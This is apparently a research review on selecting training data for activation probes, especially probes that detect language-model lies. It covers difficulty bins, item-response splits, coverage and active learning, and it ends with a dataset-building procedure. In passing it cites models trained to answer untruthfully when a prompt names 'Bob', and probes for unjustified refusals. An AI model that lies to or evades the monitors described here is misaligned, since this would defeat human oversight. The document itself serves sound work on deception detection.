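Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether item difficulty helps choose training data, in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They took the published answers of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks, estimated every question's difficulty with a 1PL, and divided each benchmark into ten equal bins from easiest to hardest. They then fine-tuned seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on one bin at a time, and compared each model's accuracy on the other nine bins before and after fine-tuning.

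Training helped most on questions of similar difficulty to the training questions. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty widened, and training sometimes made the model worse. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, models trained on the easiest questions did well on other easy ones but got worse on the harder half. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions lowered accuracy on easy ones. But on ARC, a set of school science questions, training on questions of any difficulty had almost no effect, and on GSM8K the Qwen models generalised moderately well while the Llama models mostly did not.

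These results are a good reason not to train only on the hardest or only on the easiest examples. They don't show that deliberately mixing difficulties works better than sampling at random, because Kordi and colleagues did not train on mixed bins. The hardest bins may also contain more wrong answer keys.

Earlier studies found easy data more useful. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that training on easy examples produced 70–100% of the improvement on hard examples that training on hard data did. Easy data could even be the better choice when hard examples cost more to collect or had more label errors. Kordi and colleagues think the findings differ partly because earlier studies used human measures of difficulty and only two or three difficulty levels. In their data, human measures such as school grade correlated only weakly with item difficulty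 on most benchmarks.

For probes, the older evidence also favours easy data. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested truth probes on models that gave untruthful answers when the prompt mentioned "Bob". Training only on easy examples made the probes slightly worse on hard ones, but they still recovered much of the truth on hard questions in prompts that mentioned Bob. Probes plausibly generalise better across difficulty than fine-tuning does, because they use what the model already represents, while fine-tuning changes the model. Establishing this would require a test with difficulties estimated from probes.

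### Splitting data by item parameters

In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Cardoso, Santos and colleagues (2025) used all three parameters of the 3PL to divide four medical datasets, each with 270 to 768 patients, into training and test sets. They generated 100 classifiers from ten families of algorithm and used their answers on held-out patients to estimate each patient's difficulty, discrimination and guessing floor. They then sorted the patients by one parameter at a time, trained new classifiers on the first 70% and tested them on the rest. For comparison, they made balanced splits, with low, medium and high values in both parts, and three random splits.

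On the liver disease dataset, splits balanced by difficulty or guessing gave an average accuracy of about 0.71, roughly the same as random splits. This is weak evidence for either method, because always predicting the larger class, which has 71% of the patients, would do as well. Training on the patients with the highest guessing floors and testing on those with the lowest gave 0.50, and the reverse gave 0.51. But on the heart disease dataset, training on patients with low guessing floors and testing on those with high ones gave the best average recall, the share of real cases that a classifier finds.

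Each of these splits changes both the training set and the test set, so a low score could come from poor training examples or hard test examples. Measuring the value of the training examples would have required using the same test set for every split. The 3PL model's estimates of the guessing floor are also uncertain because it was fitted to responses from only 100 related classifiers.

Neither Kordi and colleagues nor Cardoso and colleagues trained deception probes, or any other probes on a language model's activations.

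### Coverage matters more than difficulty for activation probes

The closest test on activation probes is *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026). It covers three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm somebody, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of these conversations and tested them on 14 separate datasets. "Difficulty" here means how many examples of one kind a probe needs before it does well on that kind, not the item parameter b.

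The main measure is the half-gain size, the number of training examples a probe needs to make half of its eventual improvement. The second column gives this size when all the training examples are of the kind being tested. The third shows how many times more examples the probe needs when the training set mixes all the kinds. The last gives the AUROC of probes trained on one kind and tested on the others.

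| Concept | Half-gain size, same kind | Multiplier for a mixed set | AUROC on other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 7 | about 1 | 0.98 |
| Harmful reply | 7 | about 2 | 0.86 |
| Following instructions | 11 | about 5 | 0.80 |

Within a single kind of example, probes for the three concepts need similar amounts of data. The instruction-following probes need much more overall because examples of one failure, such as an unjustified refusal, help little with another, such as ignoring a newly supplied document. Differences in transfer explain 79% of the gap in half-gain size (on a log scale) between instruction-following and the other two concepts, or 66% with real conversations instead of generated ones.

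Checkervarty offers a rule for planning a dataset. With K kinds of example and an average AUROC of T on the other kinds, the multiplier is roughly:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

R is 1 if transfer is perfect and K if transfer is no better than chance, in which case the builder needs a full set of examples for every kind. The rule came within a factor of two of the measured multiplier for 12 of the 14 test sets with real data and 8 of the 13 with generated data.

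None of the three concepts is deception, but deception probably resembles instruction-following more than it resembles high-stakes situations. Goyal and colleagues' probes reached an average AUROC of 0.67 on unfamiliar kinds of lie. With that figure and five kinds of lie, the rule would give a multiplier of about 3.6. This is only a rough guide because those probes were not linear.

If transfer is this poor, leaving out a kind of lie is a bigger problem than choosing a
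poor example of a kind already included. Item statistics cannot be used to find the missing kind, because the response matrix has no column for it. Choosing carefully between similar examples may also help little, since the choice of facts hardly affected the deception probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained.

Poor test items can still be useful training examples. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* compared balanced training sets with sets that added hundreds of negatives to the same positives. With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on an honesty benchmark. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. Many of those negatives would probably be too easy to help rank trained probes.

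The same study used a language model to write more positive examples. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling them with real examples, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, perhaps because the generated examples were too similar in style and the probes learned that style.

### Choosing examples by their position or the probe's uncertainty

Active learning methods choose which examples to label next. *No Free Lunch in Active Learning* (Rauch, Wirth and colleagues, 2025) tested them on ten classification tasks, using logistic regression on fixed text representations from seven language models, a setting very similar to probing.

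TypiClust, which groups similar texts and picks typical members of different groups, was usually the best way to start for training sets below about 300 examples. CoreSet, which spreads its choices as widely as possible through the representation space, did worse than random selection. Coverage therefore seems to require typical examples of each kind rather than the most unusual ones.

In later rounds, choosing the examples the classifier was least certain about worked well. Margin sampling, one such method, performed best in over 35% of cases, but no method was best on every task. The advantage of starting with TypiClust usually disappeared within 5 to 10 rounds. On a two-class task about whether a sentence answers a question, a TypiClust start was barely better than a random one, even with 50 examples. Most deception datasets also have two classes, so TypiClust is unlikely to produce large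 gains on them.

These tests drew training and test examples from the same tasks. Training on an uncertain example near the boundary of a familiar task may not help a probe detect a new kind of lie.

### Scores designed for training data

Before 2025, researchers developed several scores for individual training examples. *Dataset Cartography* (2020) tracks the probability that a model gives to each example's correct label during training. The average is the example's confidence, and the standard deviation is its variability. An example is easy if it has high confidence and low variability, hard if both are low, and ambiguous if its variability is high.

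Training on ambiguous examples improved results on data from other sources. Many of the hard examples were mislabelled, and training could fail altogether without any easy examples. *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps* (2022) later reported that small training sets made of ambiguous examples did worse, so choosing such examples may be risky for probe builders who have only a few hundred examples in total.

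Like item discrimination, the maps also cannot separate mislabelled examples from those that break a bias in the data. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) trained a weak model that relied on such biases, and found that the examples the model got confidently wrong fell in the same region of the map as many mislabelled ones.

Nobody appears to have tested dataset cartography on activation probes. A penalised logistic probe has a single best set of weights, and the path training takes towards them depends partly on arbitrary settings such as the step size. A more natural version would use the average and spread of each example's scores across many held-out probes. A response matrix already contains these scores. If answers are marked only right or wrong, the spread would add no information, because the pass rate determines it.

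Pointwise usable information, or PVI, compares two classifiers. In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021), one classifier sees the input x and the other sees no input, so the second can learn only how common each label is. If g(y | x) and g₀(y) are the probabilities they give to the correct label y, then:

PVI = −log₂ g₀(y) + log₂ g(y | x)

In a balanced two-label dataset, g₀(y) is 0.5 and the first term is 1 bit. A probe that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 has a PVI of 0.85 bits on that example, compared with 0 bits at 0.5 and −2.32 bits at 0.1. PVI therefore ranks examples in such a dataset in the same order as the probe's probability for the correct label. It also counts a confound as usable information. A probe that detects only compliance would have a high PVI on true replies that comply and a negative PVI on true replies that disobey.

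### Examples that push a steering vector the wrong way

Steering is another way to score examples in a concept dataset. A steering vector is the average difference between activations for paired examples with and without a behaviour, much like a difference-of-means probe. Researchers add it to a model's activations to make the behaviour more likely. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) added different multiples of the vector to measure its effect on each test question. A question's steerability is the slope of the model's preference for the target answer against the multiple.

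On several of the 40 datasets, the steering vector had the opposite of its intended effect on nearly half of the questions. Steerability often depended on whether the target answer was option A or B, or "Yes" or "No", even though the training data was balanced between them. Balancing a surface feature may therefore not remove its influence.

Steerability measures how the vector affects a question, so a negative value doesn't mean that the question would make a bad training example. To measure how a training pair affects the vector, a researcher would remove the pair and recompute the vector. With 400 pairs, each contributes 1/400 of the average, so removing one would usually change very little. Removing a whole group of pairs, such as those built from one template, would be more informative.

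In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) studied 36 datasets and found that steering was more reliable when the training pairs' activation differences pointed in similar directions. The study compared datasets, so it doesn't show that removing the pairs whose differences point in other directions would help. Those pairs might be the ones that separate the intended concept from a confound.

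Any score for selecting examples needs to be compared with random selection, as Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) did in *Genesis Steering*. They ranked examples by how likely a model was to have seen them in its own fine-tuning, then built vectors from the top 128 refusals and the top 128 compliant replies. They compared these with vectors from ten random subsets of the same size, measuring the share of prompts on which each vector could change the model's response.

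On Tülu-3-8B, whose fine-tuning data was in the pool, selection raised this share by only 0.009 to 0.014 compared with random choice, and even the largest gain could have been due to chance. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, selection lowered it by 0.058 to 0.454. The scores used for selection are not item statistics, but the experiment shows that a selection rule can seem harmless on one model and do much worse than random choice on another.

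### A procedure for choosing training examples

1. **Set quotas by content.** List the kinds of lie that the probe should detect and the confounds that could replace the concept, then reserve places for each before calculating any statistics. For every confound, include true and false replies for which it suggests the wrong label. A pilot probe trained on each kind and tested on the others shows where transfer is poor and more examples are needed.

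2. **Use item statistics to order the review.** Grade each candidate with probes that did not train on it, and calculate its pass rate and item-rest correlation within its own kind. Read the examples with the lowest values first, correct any wrong labels, and keep valid examples even if most probes fail them.

3. **Fill the quotas at random.** After merging near-copies, draw the remaining examples at random within each kind. If the builder also wants to try selecting by difficulty or discrimination, that set should follow the same quotas and use the same corrected labels.

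4. **Compare sets of equal size.** Train probes on the selected set, on random sets with the same quotas, and on random sets without quotas, keeping the layer and penalty fixed. Comparing the first two isolates the effect of the item statistics, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of coverage. A useless selection rule would beat all of ten random sets about 9% of the time, and all of 19 about 5% of the time.

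5. **Test on unseen datasets.** The test datasets should come from sources that played no part in the item statistics or in any choice of settings. Report each one separately, since an average can hide a complete failure on one kind of lie, and repeat the comparison on a second language model.
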